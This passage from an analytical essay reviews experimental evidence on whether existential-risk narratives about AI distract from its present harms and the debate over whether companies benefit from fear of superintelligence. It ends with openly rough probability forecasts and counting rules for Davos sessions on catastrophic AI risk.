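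The distraction claim is partly testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

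The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Effect of existential headlines, earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12, not significant |
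| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment), borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment), not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The researchers adjusted these significance tests for the large number of hypotheses they tested. The drop of 0.42 is the only result that points towards distraction. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and rated present harms as more likely, whatever they had read.

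This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiment, goes further, arguing that worries about AI generally reinforce one another. The small rise in the first row of the table fits that view, but it was weaker the second time.

Survey respondents can give every danger a high score, but a minister at a forum who spends an hour on one subject has an hour less for others. The experiments measured roughly how much concern people felt, while critics of Davos or Bletchley often object to the share of attention a subject receives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly takes the experiments as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators'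 attention.

Catastrophic risk dropped out of the summit declarations as coverage of other subjects grew. If there was any displacement, then, other subjects displaced catastrophic risk, which is the reverse of what critics fear. The experiments provide little evidence about this reverse effect, because the published test measures how headlines about existential risk affect concern about present harms.

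### Does talk of superintelligence serve the companies?

A more political complaint is that companies benefit from the fear. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are the ones building it, and that the warnings make them look indispensable. According to this argument, if the technology is coming anyway and only a few companies can keep humanity safe from it, those companies need a great deal of money, little regulation and control over the important decisions. O'Sullivan considers forecasts that human-level AI is five to twenty years away especially convenient, because that is near enough to justify investment now and distant enough to put off accountability.

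Meanwhile, he argues, regulators write rules for future models and neglect people AI already harms. His examples include warehouse workers whose movements are controlled by software and badly paid moderators who view violent material to help train AI systems to filter it.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who responded to evidence of harm in 1953 by calling for more research. The cigarette makers spread doubt about a present danger, whereas AI companies, he says, flood the debate with possible future dangers. In *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and thinks executives have moved on from extinction to warnings about jobs.

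One reply to the distraction argument is that it reverses cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps, one of which is that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting speed of development made people more worried. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms. O'Sullivan's own history traces the idea of existential risk to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, which shows that companies did not invent it.

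Research on lobbying also fits the theory poorly. If fear of extinction were the industry's main tool for avoiding regulation, companies should use it when they argue against rules. Birhane and colleagues found 11 recurring arguments in news reports about regulation, and none was about extinction. They didn't study pitches to investors, so fear could still help companies raise money. But when companies resist rules, they mostly seem to talk about innovation, red tape and foreign competition.

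O'Sullivan's examples from government were also out of date when he wrote. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked eleven months earlier, and Britain's frontier AI taskforce, whose successor had by then dropped "Safety" from its name. Political interest in catastrophic risk was falling during 2025 while companies' spending on AI kept growing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the spending depended on fear of catastrophe.

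None of these replies shows that executives are sincere. A warning is easy to give, and we would expect one from both worried and cynical executives. Support for a specific law that would bind the speaker's own company is more informative, particularly if the company's lobbyists also support it. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly favour regulation are much less supportive in private. But executives' motives don't determine whether the danger is real, and independent scientists such as Bengio also take it seriously.

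The two sides agree more on remedies than on motives. O'Sullivan suggests that developers could be required to demonstrate safety before deployment, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear loss of control want the same measures. A forum that focused on voluntary codes would disappoint both sides.

### A forecast for the next Davos meetings

Whether a forum widens or narrows attention probably depends more on what happened before the meeting than on the forum itself. The table gives the expected effect of each condition, other things being equal.

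| Condition before the meeting | Amount | Share | Remedies discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious AI incident in the previous six months | Up | Up | More talk of compulsory testing and reporting |
| Governments are negotiating safety rules to a deadline | Up | Slightly up | More talk of binding limits |
| Company heads back specific laws that would bind them | Up | Up | More talk of binding limits |
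| Heavy investment in AI and no recent incident | Little change | Down | Mostly voluntary |
| Sponsors that sell AI choose more of the topics | Little change | Down | Mostly voluntary |

On balance, conditions favour wider attention to catastrophic AI risk at Davos in January 2027. The incidents of summer 2026 are recent, company heads have called for a slower pace, and governments will meet again in New York in May and Geneva in June. But investment is very high, and the alliance's work leans towards adoption. There is perhaps an 85 percent chance that Davos will hold more public sessions mainly about catastrophic AI risk than it did in 2026, and a 60 percent chance that these sessions will make up a larger share of all AI sessions. There is about a 40 percent chance that somebody will propose a binding limit in at least half of them. These figures are rough judgements, given mainly so that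 the forecast can be checked.

Checking it requires the same counting rules every year, preferably written down before the programme comes out:

- Count the public sessions mainly about AI, then those whose published description is mainly about loss of control, mass-casualty misuse or a similar catastrophe.
- For each session on catastrophic risk, record whether any speaker proposes a limit that a government would enforce, and what it is.
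- Record how many of the speakers work for companies that sell AI or advice on using it.
- Note which sessions include a head of government or a minister, since a small workshop and a main-stage interview otherwise count the same.

Two people should classify the sessions separately, given how often the readers of the news articles disagreed at first. They would also need to apply the same rules to the 2025 and 2026 programmes to get a baseline. The numbers will be small, so one or two extra sessions could change the share noticeably without meaning much. Outsiders can't count the private meetings, where attention might change differently.

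The January 2028 meeting will be more informative than the one in 2027. A rise in the share in 2027 would be unsurprising after the incidents, and nearly every other gathering of leaders will probably show one too. If 2027 then passes without another serious incident, there is perhaps a 70 percent chance that the share will fall back, much as infectious disease fell in the Forum's rankings after the pandemic. If it doesn't fall after such a year, and speakers are still proposing binding limits, that would be some of the first good evidence that the Forum can sustain attention to the subject without new incidents.
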